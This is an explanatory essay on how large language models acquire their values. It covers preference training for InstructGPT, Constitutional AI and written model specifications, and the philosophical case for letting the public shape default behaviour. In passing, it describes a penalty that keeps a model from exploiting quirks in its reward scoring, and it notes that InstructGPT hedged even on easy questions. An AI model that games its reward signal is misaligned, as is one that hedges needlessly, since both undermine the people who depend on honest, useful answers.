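# Public participation in shaping the values and behaviour of large language models

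## How a language model gets its values, and who decides them now

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of responding to questions. The developer then trains it further, a step known as fine-tuning, to adjust how it answers, what it declines to do and what tone it takes. Pretraining also influences a model's outlook, but most of the deliberate decisions about values come afterwards.

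Those decisions show most clearly in a model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. Suppose a user asks whether universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached, would help the US economy. The model could argue that it would, argue that it would not, set out the considerations on each side, or decline to discuss it. Economic research can show that some answers are false, but it is not enough to determine which of the remaining responses the model should give, partly because "help" means faster growth to one person and less poverty to another. Someone has to choose the default, which then applies to everyone who asks. The choice also affects recipients, the people who have not prompted the model themselves but who read its output or are treated by an organisation according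 to it.

Developers shape a model's values and behaviour in two main ways, which they usually combine. They collect preference feedback, which consists of people's rankings or ratings of alternative answers. They also write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave.

### Training on people's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the preference route in unusual detail. The researchers worked at OpenAI and turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. They hired contracted annotators, people a developer pays to rate or write answers under its instructions.

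The annotators first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and an annotator ranked them. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers, depending on its length. For the basic income prompt, an annotator might rank a two-sided answer above an enthusiastic one, and both above a refusal.

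From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between two numbers stands for the probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices the annotators made. In the last step, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty for straying too far from the earlier, imitation-trained version keeps the model from exploiting quirks in the scoring. No person ranks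 answers at this stage, so the annotators' judgements reach the language model only through the reward model's predictions of their choices.

The method has a large effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Value choices enter well before anyone ranks an answer, beginning with the prompts. Most of the prompts for the ranking stage came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people connected to the company. More than 96% of the data was in English. Annotators marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Questions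 like the one about basic income were therefore rare, and the model's answers to them would depend largely on what it had learned from other subjects. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 articles on training with human feedback in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, and point out that how far such lessons carry over is an open question.

The researchers also wrote the annotators' instructions. While collecting the training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The rating form had separate boxes to tick if an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. The researchers had also asked annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions, such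 as what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, though many readers would welcome the same hedging in an answer about basic income.

### Interpreters of the rules, and sources of values

Contracted annotators apply somebody else's rules to individual cases, which in part requires interpretation. OpenAI selected its annotators with this in mind. Candidates ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. During the project, the researchers answered annotators' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

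Written instructions do not settle every comparison, however. For example, instructions to prefer the helpful, truthful and harmless answer do not rank two accurate answers about basic income, one focused on the cost to taxpayers and the other on child poverty. In the guidance for its final evaluation, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and ended by telling them to use their best judgement. Annotators therefore decide such cases by their own values.

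Developers differ in how much they leave to that judgement. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose annotators for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. When the researchers checked afterwards, they and the annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers should state openly whether they want annotators to apply a rule or give their own view, because the two produce different kinds of data. They add that detailed rules have not reliably removed disagreement.

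At OpenAI, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. They still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The figure combines stories, summaries and rewriting tasks with the occasional controversial question, so it is a poor guide to how often annotators would agree about basic income. To save money, OpenAI had only one person rank the answers in most cases, so where two annotators would have disagreed, the data usually recorded the view of whichever one happened to get the task.

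### How few people did the work

The researchers hired about 40 annotators for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with it. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Nationality could matter when annotators judge answers to a question about the US economy.

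Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose preferences they had aligned their model to. They named the annotators, themselves, because they wrote the instructions, and the customers whose prompts they used. They wrote that none of these groups was representative of the people who use language models or are affected by them, and they did not claim that any of the groups was the right source of preferences. They also doubted that wider participation would be enough, because no single model can match everyone's preferences at once. A second set of contractors, who had produced no training data and had not been screened, liked InstructGPT about as much as the original team did. That is fair evidence that the model had not simply learned the preferences of 40 individuals, but it is little evidence about the wider public, because the new contractors came from the same two vendors.

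Other projects relied on even fewer people. Kirk and colleagues report that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and that five people supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. The Anthropic figure dates from when the company's researchers singled out their most prolific annotators. The workforce changed as the project went on, so the share in the finished dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons may be somewhat different. Of the 50 papers in the review that used human feedback to steer large language models, most relied on fewer than 100 people, and only nine documented their workforce well.

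All of these figures describe research from 2023 or earlier.

### Training on a written specification

The other route puts many of the decisions into a written text. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless model without people labelling harmful answers. They started with a model that would help with anything. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted the same model to criticise its answer using a written principle. The criticism identified the invasion of privacy, and a further prompt produced a revised answer that advised against the idea. They repeated this cycle with randomly drawn principles, then fine-tuned a model on the final revised answers.

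Their prompts were likely to draw out harmful answers, so basic income would not have come up, but the procedure is easy to apply to it. Suppose the first answer is a one-sided case for the policy and the specification contains a principle about balance on political questions. The criticism is that the answer leaves out the cost and the possible effect on work. The revision adds both, and the developer trains on it.

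A second stage resembles the preference route, except that a model does the ranking. The model compares two answers against a principle and picks the one that fits it better, and these choices train a reward model. Bai and colleagues used machine rankings only for harmlessness and kept human rankings for helpfulness.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" presents written principles as more open than human rankings, because anyone can read a page of principles but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of private rankings add up to. The paper used about ten principles, describes their selection as "fairly ad hoc", and says a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them. Kirk and colleagues, however, object that words such as "ethical" and "harmless" win general assent only because they are abstract, and that people interpret them differently. In this method, a model interprets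 them. What it treats as a balanced answer on basic income, for example, depends on its pretraining and any earlier human feedback, so annotators still influence the result indirectly.

A single document can also serve both routes. In May 2024, OpenAI published a specification for its models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described it as guidance for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on preference feedback. Used this way, the specification becomes the annotators' instructions.

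### Who writes the specifications in 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec separates a small set of hard rules, which no user or business can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default that, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction should override. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, is a long essay addressed mainly to the model. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude by default to give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer opinions, though businesses deploying it may change this.

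Under either document, the basic income question should get a two-sided answer. The constitution calls for Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but a person or a model must still judge whether economists have reached a consensus on, for example, how cash payments affect employment.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher, wrote most of the constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The acknowledgements also credit three other senior contributors, several dozen colleagues, Claude models that commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text, and 17 outside commenters, including a Catholic bishop. Askell leads the team that shapes Claude's character. In an interview for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), she described this work as teaching models to be good in the way that people teach one another.

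Authorship is more widely shared at OpenAI. Any employee may propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the result. OpenAI has also consulted outsiders, including around 1,000 people in pilot studies, but its staff write the text.

Who writes a model's specification may matter no less as models become more capable. OpenAI argues that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs between values a model should make. The company adds that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make those decisions and people would have nothing definite to debate. This is a sound argument for having a written specification, but it does not settle who should write it.

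In their announcements, the companies give far less detail about today's annotators than Ouyang and colleagues gave about theirs. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and does not mention human raters. Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, thinks such a document is more important for creating and grading training data than for instructing the model directly. He also counts people who help create training data among its readers, so humans still do some of this work. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes the number of annotators, their countries or their rate of agreement, and the 2022 figures can't be assumed to describe current practice.

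### Where the public could come in

People outside the companies could take part at three points in this process. One is feedback on answers. Members of the public could rank replies to the basic income question alongside contracted annotators or instead of them. The developer would still choose the prompts and write the instructions unless it gave up those tasks too.

The public could also shape the text of the specification, by proposing, amending or voting on the principle that governs political questions. Anthropic has already trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public helped to write.

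The last stage is evaluation of the finished model. OpenAI now publishes Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that measure how closely its models follow its Model Spec. A model could pass all of them even if most people disagreed with the Model Spec. Finding out whether people disagree would require asking them to judge the model's answers.

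## The argument for giving the public a say

Members of the public could take part in shaping a model, but that does not show that they should. The main argument that they should has four premises:

1. A model's default behaviour requires choices between values that facts do not settle.
2. Those choices have large effects on users and recipients.
3. People who face such effects have a claim to a say in the choices, unless their own consent or an easy exit already protects them.
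4. A developer's staff and contracted annotators cannot stand in for them.

The conclusion is that the public should help specify default behaviour, though not necessarily in place of the annotators. Critics dispute each premise, and some of their objections are partly right.

### Choices that facts do not settle

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that a developer cannot avoid choosing values by letting a model learn them from what people say and do. The developer must still decide whose behaviour the model should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are cruel or fanatical. People can also be mistaken, so the fact that they do something is not in itself a reason for a model to do it.

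In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a language model to a judge. A judge looks first to statutes and past cases. When these support several rulings equally well, the judge chooses between them based on considerations such as justice or good policy. A model similarly draws on patterns in past text, and when these allow several replies, it chooses between them using the values instilled in training.

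One objection is that safety questions need expertise. Most people can't judge whether a description of a laboratory method would help someone make a dangerous virus, so the factual part of such questions belongs to specialists. But once the specialists have estimated the risk, someone still has to decide how many honest students a model should turn away to reduce it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes several ways to divide the work. For example, the public could name the considerations that matter in a case, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. The objection limits what developers should ask the public, but it doesn't refute the first premise.

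A bolder version of the objection is that there are experts on values too. Schuster and Kilov (2025) reply in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that nobody knows how to identify them. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show who is right, but no such test can settle a disagreement between two ethicists.

Experts could instead use a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. It scores each option under several moral views and weights the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a two-sided answer on basic income scores 10 under one view and 2 under another, while a refusal scores 4 and 9. A designer who is 70% confident in the first view gets 7.6 for the two-sided answer and 5.5 for the refusal, and so prefers the two-sided answer. A designer who is 70%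 confident in the second view gets 4.4 and 7.5, and so prefers the refusal. The rule doesn't determine whose confidence levels to use. Gabriel similarly points out that people using such methods would still have to convince others who reasonably hold different degrees of confidence.

### Small effects on a great many people

Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that a very small influence on each person can add up to a great deal of power over a population. A single answer about basic income will rarely change anyone's life, but suppose 100 million voters are evenly divided in an election. If a widely used model caused one voter in 500 to change sides, all in the same direction, it would create a margin of 400,000 votes. Lazar cites research suggesting that people who write with the help of an opinionated model come to share some of its opinions.

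Developers cannot avoid making value judgements by trying to be neutral. Lazar notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, online platforms that only wanted to direct people to reliable information still had to decide what to show first and what to leave out.

A widely used model can affect people more than individual human decision-makers do. When human managers screen job applications, their prejudices differ, so an applicant whom one manager rejects may impress the next. If most employers used the same model, the applicant would face the same bias at all of them. Schuster and Kilov make this point about self-driving cars. Some human drivers protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians, but if all cars followed such a rule, pedestrians would face that danger throughout the transport system.

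Much of this case rests on arithmetic and on experience with search engines and social media, so the size of the effects still needs to be tested. The case also does not apply to some defaults, such as whether a model uses bullet points or makes jokes, which involve values only weakly and matter little. Gabriel suggests that less powerful systems may not need public endorsement, while those that make decisions on a national or international scale may. The second premise is most plausible for models with very many users, when they deal with political questions, personal advice or decisions about other people.

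### A slanted newspaper and an assistant for a billion people

If a small newspaper with 5,000 readers favoured basic income and chose its stories accordingly, few people would think its readers were entitled to vote on its editorial line. But if a billion people consulted a single AI assistant with the same slant, many people would feel that the company that runs it owed those users something that the newspaper does not owe its readers.

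The number of readers a newspaper has and the lack of alternatives to it matter separately. Suppose a newspaper with 5,000 readers gains a billion more, but rival papers remain just as easy to buy. Its influence is now a public concern, but readers who dislike it can still switch to a rival. If it instead keeps its 5,000 readers but is the only source of news in an isolated town, those readers have a complaint even though there are few of them. Adding rivals does not help if they all have the same slant, or if readers can't tell what the slant is. Slant is harder to detect in an assistant, because each user sees only a private conversation, while everyone can inspect the same edition of a newspaper.

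Steingrüber and Baum examine exit in more detail, using the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They argue that if the user can easily turn to another assistant or walk to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket is to its customers. This no longer holds if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and is very difficult to avoid. Their remedy is to keep several assistants with different values available. This seriously challenges the case for participation, because competition might protect users without anyone consulting the public.

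Competition protects some people better than others. Dissatisfied users with a real choice can switch, which weakens their claim to a say. A job applicant cannot switch, because the employer picked the model. Switching also does not protect people from the effects of other people's use. A voter who stops using a slanted assistant still lives under the government that its remaining users helped to elect.

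Consent has similar gaps. Users who accept the terms of service may do so only because every alternative has similar terms, and recipients usually haven't agreed to anything.

Many users can also personalise their assistant. Someone who wants the best case for basic income can ask for it, which removes much of the users' complaint about the default. Personalisation helps less with people who never change a setting, and it doesn't affect the rules that no user can override. It may make matters worse for recipients, since an employer could adjust the model to suit its own preferences.

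The remaining objection is that a company may choose its own product's voice, as a newspaper does. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, accepts that holders of power may act alone in some domains. He also counts media companies among the intermediaries that have long shaped what people know. He thinks algorithmic systems are different because one executive can quickly change how they treat billions of people, without anyone else's cooperation, and tailor the effect to each person.

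The objection holds for a model's name, humour and tone, and for small or openly partisan products. For example, a company that sold a socialist study assistant would not owe the general public a vote on the assistant's opinions. The objection becomes weaker as a product becomes the usual way to find information or make decisions about other people.

The third premise therefore holds, but some people have stronger claims than others. Recipients have the strongest claims, although they are often the hardest to identify, and deciding who counts as a recipient is a separate problem. Users with good alternatives have weaker claims.

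### Why staff and annotators are poor substitutes

InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged that their small team of annotators was unrepresentative. A company could hire a larger and more varied group, and there is some evidence that annotators' identities affect the resulting model. Schuster and Kilov argue that hiring such a group would still not make annotation a democratic procedure.

They compare it with a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ. Voters know the proposal, can argue about it beforehand and can see how their votes produce the result. Annotators who judge individual transplant cases have no proposal to consider and do not discuss the cases with one another. They take instructions from the developer, and even after the system is trained, they can't trace how their judgements affected it. For these reasons,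 an annotator's rating is not a vote, and nobody has authorised the annotator to vote on their behalf.

Staff understand the models better than annotators do, but they answer to their employer. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, that he did not think any single small group could be trusted always to make the best choices for the rest of humanity. He also gave commercial and political reasons for public input. Models that suit local customs may sell better, and legislators may intervene less severely if models behave as people want. These motives do not undermine his first reason, but they are grounds for checking how much influence a company gives the people it consults.

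A defender of the staff could answer that good judgement matters more than being representative, because majorities can be wrong or oppressive. Gabriel agrees that they can, noting that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting only when voters are more likely to be right than wrong. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, on which people vote independently. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 2%. A shared prejudice can make voters more likely to be wrong than right, and it also means that their errors are not independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could also invoke the theorem. They see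 a tension in relying on it, because it assumes that questions about values have correct answers, while much of the case for democratic methods begins from doubt about whether they do.

The theorem is therefore a weak defence of public judgement. A better reply is that staff share many of the errors of their time, so the risk of moral error counts against giving any one group the last word. Rights can also limit what a majority may decide. Gabriel proposes human rights as a possible basis, because people from many traditions support them for different reasons. He notes a trade-off between rights against being harmed, which have wide support but leave many questions open, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance but have less support. The objection holds against unrestricted majority rule, but it does not show that a developer should leave the public out.

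### Whether existing institutions would do the job better

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that the public already has better ways to exercise its say. This is part of the position of the philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, who opposes the demand for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

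- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy.
- Participation overlaps with existing forms of governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates new problems.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

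The newspaper comparison partly answers his first objection. It suggests that justification is needed where people are unable to leave, even if it isn't needed for every AI product. His point about the burden of participation is sound for proposals to consult everyone about everything, because participation takes time and people with more free time can more easily take part. A developer can reduce this problem by drawing a sample and paying its members, so that most people give up no time. Everyone outside the sample must then trust that it was fair.

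Overlap with existing institutions is a harder problem. Legislatures and regulators can compel a company to act, and voters can remove the politicians responsible, but a consultation provides neither power. Schuster and Kilov also prefer indirect democratic oversight, combined with systems that can give reasons for their decisions and ways for people to contest them. They point to public health officials and car designers, who are not elected but can explain their choices and work under laws that elected bodies can change.

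This argument is persuasive for decisions about jobs, welfare benefits or criminal sentences, and developers should not use a public consultation as a substitute for law in these areas. The argument is less persuasive for the many ordinary defaults in a model's behaviour. Legislation is too slow and general to settle how a model should answer each contested question, and a government that dictated a model's answer on basic income would create its own danger. National institutions also represent only their own citizens, while Gabriel expects advanced AI to be global and difficult to divide by country. Companies will therefore continue to make many of these choices, with or without the public's help. Regulation and participation are also compatible, since a regulator could require a developer to consult people and publish the results.

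Part of the dispute is about what "democratizing AI" means. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) note this disagreement in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* and identify eight common sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions. Lee's talk distinguished four meanings: wider access to AI, wider opportunities to build with it, a wider distribution of its profits and wider influence over decisions about it. The conclusion here concerns only influence over decisions about default behaviour. Himmelreich's objections to broad participation in all of AI governance apply less strongly to this narrower conclusion.

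### Power that people can accept

The main argument is based on how language models affect people's lives. A separate argument, about power itself, is that those who govern many people owe them a justification they can accept, even when the results are good.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar argues that developers who train a model to follow their rules govern its users, because they decide what users can do with it. He holds that such power must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with the authority to hold it. Companies that say they align their models with human values address only the first of these requirements.

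Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures apparently faultless. But the board exists because the company created it, and he concludes that it lacks the authority to govern. In his view, that authority must come from the governed community through democratic procedures.

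A developer that consulted the public but could ignore the answers would fail this standard for much the same reason as the Oversight Board. If Lazar's argument is correct, it supports giving the public real power over the decision, well beyond the modest role in the main argument.

Gabriel argues for a fair process for a different reason. Even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade all reasonable people to accept it. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed, which could become a form of domination. He therefore asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly, and considers three methods. The first is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society,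 a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. The third is to add up individual views or use voting and discussion.

Only Gabriel's third approach, voting, requires the public to do anything. A philosopher working alone could apply the veil of ignorance, so accepting Gabriel's case for fairness does not commit anyone to public participation. On his account, voting adds people's actual endorsement, which can make principles binding on them in a way that a good argument does not. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly holds that the principles for an assistant should come from fair social deliberation and have people's active support.

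*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises theorists who equate legitimacy with public acceptance, or with qualities such as fairness and expertise. A model whose answers do well in opinion polls has public acceptance, which is useful, but this does not give its developer a right to govern.

Democratic procedures face what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. Every vote needs rules about who may take part and how to count the results. These rules reflect values that some people may reasonably reject, and a vote on the rules would need rules too. States face the same difficulty and still hold elections, so developers need not give up on public input, but they have good reason to publish their procedures and let outsiders challenge them. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that the principles everyone can accept may be too general to guide a model. If so, the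 developer would have to fill in the details and would again be imposing its own values.

### Harms that developers miss

The other argument is that people who live with a system's effects may notice harms that its developers do not. For example, someone who has lived on welfare benefits might see that a model's summary of a claimant's file makes a missed appointment look like dishonesty, while an engineer who has never claimed benefits might find nothing wrong with it. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) argues that community-based work can bring in this kind of local knowledge and make AI less harmful, if organisers think carefully about who takes part.

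Even a company that cared only about the quality of its product would have reason to listen to the public, so this argument does not depend on any theory of rights or authority. It requires only that people sometimes report a problem that the developer can then investigate, so it holds even though people do not always know what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum mention the objection that voters sometimes seem to act against their own interests.

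A random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and perhaps none with experience of the harm in question. A developer looking for unknown harms would do better to approach the groups most likely to suffer them. It could interview them and still make every decision itself. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects on public input that OpenAI funded in 2023, and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Groups that organise themselves can raise harms that companies did not think to ask about.

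### Safety limits and the reach of the conclusion

The main argument supports a role for the public but leaves open how much power the public should have, which could range from answering a survey to making a binding decision. It also does not require every model to have the same values. Steingrüber and Baum warn against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned, and a public process that gave every assistant identical defaults would remove the option of switching to one with different defaults, which now protects some users.

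Public opinion also cannot settle questions of fact. If trials of basic income showed a particular effect on employment, a model should report it accurately, no matter how many people wanted a different result. The public's role is to decide how models should present the considerations that the evidence does not settle.

Public support would not justify removing a safety limit. A rule against a model helping to make biological weapons protects the people an attack would kill, many of whom may live outside the country that voted to remove it. Their claim not to be killed is much stronger than anyone's claim to a say in how a model behaves. The public can still help identify limits that go too far, such as a refusal to explain how vaccines work, and developers can weigh these objections against specialists' estimates of the danger.

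## Who counts as the public

Some of the people with the strongest claim to a say in a model's behaviour have never used it, so a developer that wants to consult "the public" has to decide whom it means. The word can refer to at least five groups:

- users, who write the prompts
- recipients, who read an output they did not prompt, or whom somebody treats according to it
- people whom an output describes or judges, whether or not anyone acts on it
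- citizens of a state
- everyone.

One person can belong to several groups. For example, a woman might use a chatbot to write a job application, then be turned down because the employer's model summarised her application badly.

The choice of group matters most when the groups would want different answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of public input, asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge possible answers to invented prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership roles asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Another is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal.

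| "The public" means | Hiring prompt | Polygyny prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The manager, and anyone else who uses the model | Whoever asks, perhaps a foreign student or a Senegalese man considering a second marriage, and other users |
| Recipients | Women who apply for the jobs | Readers of the student's essay, or families whom an aid agency treats according to the answer |
| People described or judged | Women in general | Husbands, wives and children in polygynous families in rural Senegal |
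| Citizens of a state | Citizens of the country where the manager is hiring | Citizens of Senegal, or of the United States, where OpenAI is based |
| Everyone | All of these people and everybody else | All of these people and everybody else |

If a manager asked a model how to avoid hiring women, and only the person in the conversation mattered, the model would give the advice. Surveying all users would be better, since many of them are women who apply for jobs. But it would leave out women who don't use the model, whom the manager could turn down just as easily.

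Participants gave high ratings to discussing polygyny in a neutral tone and to mentioning its effects on gender equality. Few, if any, are likely to have lived in rural Senegal. Their ratings are some guide to what people elsewhere consider respectful, but not to whether a second wife in a Senegalese village would prefer a neutral answer or one that focused on how the arrangement disadvantages her.

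### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

Suppose OpenAI held a vote on how its models should answer questions about polygyny by default, and people disagreed over whether anyone outside Senegal should take part. A second vote to decide who may take part in the first would raise the same disagreement. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and it is part of the bootstrapping problem.

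In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland. Committed democrats disagree about whether the voters who approve it should be those of Northern Ireland alone, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. He quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes.

Arrhenius replies that finding out whom a decision affects requires an account of people's interests and evidence about the decision's consequences, not a vote. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, add that a decision can be democratic even if nobody voted on the rules behind it. They imagine a monarch who guarantees everyone a fair chance to argue their case, then hands power to the people. If the people later debate a question and vote on it, their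 decision is democratic, although a monarch made the rules.

A developer can likewise choose whom to consult without polling anyone first, but it still needs a reason. Theorists have proposed two main ones.

### People a decision affects

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, under which people should have some influence over decisions that affect them in relevant ways. He imagines that the US government holds a referendum on where to carry out a nuclear test. Fallout from a test in Nevada would harm only Americans, but the wind would carry fallout from a test near the border into Mexico. Americans vote for the border site. The result is impeccable if only citizens count, and Arrhenius takes this as a reason to reject the citizens-only rule. Letting Americans alone decide how a model describes Senegalese families would have the same defect, though with much less at stake.

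Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so giving a vote to all those affected means including everyone whom any option might affect. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, accepts that this would extend the vote on a state's decisions to people far outside its borders. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that even in an ideal world, where democracy could include everyone, there should be limits on what people vote about. Whether a model should help a manager break discrimination law is a good candidate for a question to exclude.

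Whelan and another theorist, Robert Dahl, object that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. That is impossible for a model that answers millions of different prompts. Arrhenius answers that the principle is an ideal for judging practical arrangements and need not be a procedure for each decision. A developer could therefore use it to check whether a panel has left out the people with the most to lose, without recruiting a new panel for each prompt.

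In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) criticises the principle more fundamentally. Rejected suitors care deeply about whom somebody marries, and job candidates about whom a university hires, yet neither should have a vote. She thinks the principle is more plausible as a guide to whose interests decision-makers should consider than to who should have a say. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on what is feasible, so no single rule can settle it.

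Her example is not a reason to avoid consulting women about the hiring prompt. A candidate who voted on an appointment could vote for herself, but a woman who helps decide how a model should answer such managers does not get a particular job as a result. Valentini's distinction is still useful where a vote would be impractical, because a developer can consider the interests of women who have experienced discrimination without asking each of them to vote.

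### People under the rules

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who must obey a rule. It fits the power over users that Lazar describes, since a model's refusal stops a user in Dakar just as it stops one in California. The principle therefore supports consulting users in every country, without giving priority to citizens of the developer's country.

However, the principle gives a perverse result on the hiring prompt. The manager would have a say because he or she is subject to the model's rules, while the applicants would have none unless they also used the model. Arrhenius makes a similar complaint about Swedish nuclear plants just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish law on maintaining the plants does not bind the Danes, but they could reasonably want a say in it. Valentini also doubts that being subject to a rule is enough to entitle someone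 to a say, since a teacher can set an exam without asking her pupils.

Being affected by a model is a better test of who should have a say in its defaults than being subject to its rules, because the case for public participation rests on models' effects. Users have an additional claim over refusals and limits they cannot change, because they are subject to them.

### Whether a larger stake should carry more weight

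A wife in a polygynous marriage has more at stake in what people believe about polygyny than a retired engineer in Norway. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Warren argues that a person's claim to inclusion should grow with the effect on their essential interests, by which he means their ability to develop their capacities and govern their own life.

Goodin, writing in the same volume, is more cautious. He defends one person, one vote for legislatures because they decide many matters. Some voters have more at stake in schools and others in pensions, and the differences roughly balance out. They may not balance out in a body with a single task, such as a water board, so he sees a case for weighting votes by stake there. But people would have a reason to exaggerate their stakes to gain votes, so somebody would have to measure stakes independently.

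A consultation about one default resembles the water board. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants come from polygynous families in rural Senegal. With equal votes, they have 2% of the total. If each of their votes counts ten times, they have 200 of 1,180, or about 17%, and the other participants could still outvote them. The facts of the case don't justify a multiplier of ten over any other. The 20 would also include husbands and wives, whose interests may conflict. Reporting their answers separately would avoid choosing an arbitrary weight and would show the developer where they disagree with everyone else.

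A consultation about a whole specification is more like an election to a legislature. The document covers so many subjects that people's stakes are more likely to balance across them, which makes equal votes easier to defend. That defence fails for anyone with an unusually large stake in most of the document, for instance because several organisations use models to make decisions about that person's life.

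### What companies learn from their users

Companies find it easiest to ask people who already have an account. The largest such exercise is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews and chose follow-up questions based on the replies. It asked what people would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might conflict with what they valued. Claude then categorised each interview by the person's main hope and every worry they raised.

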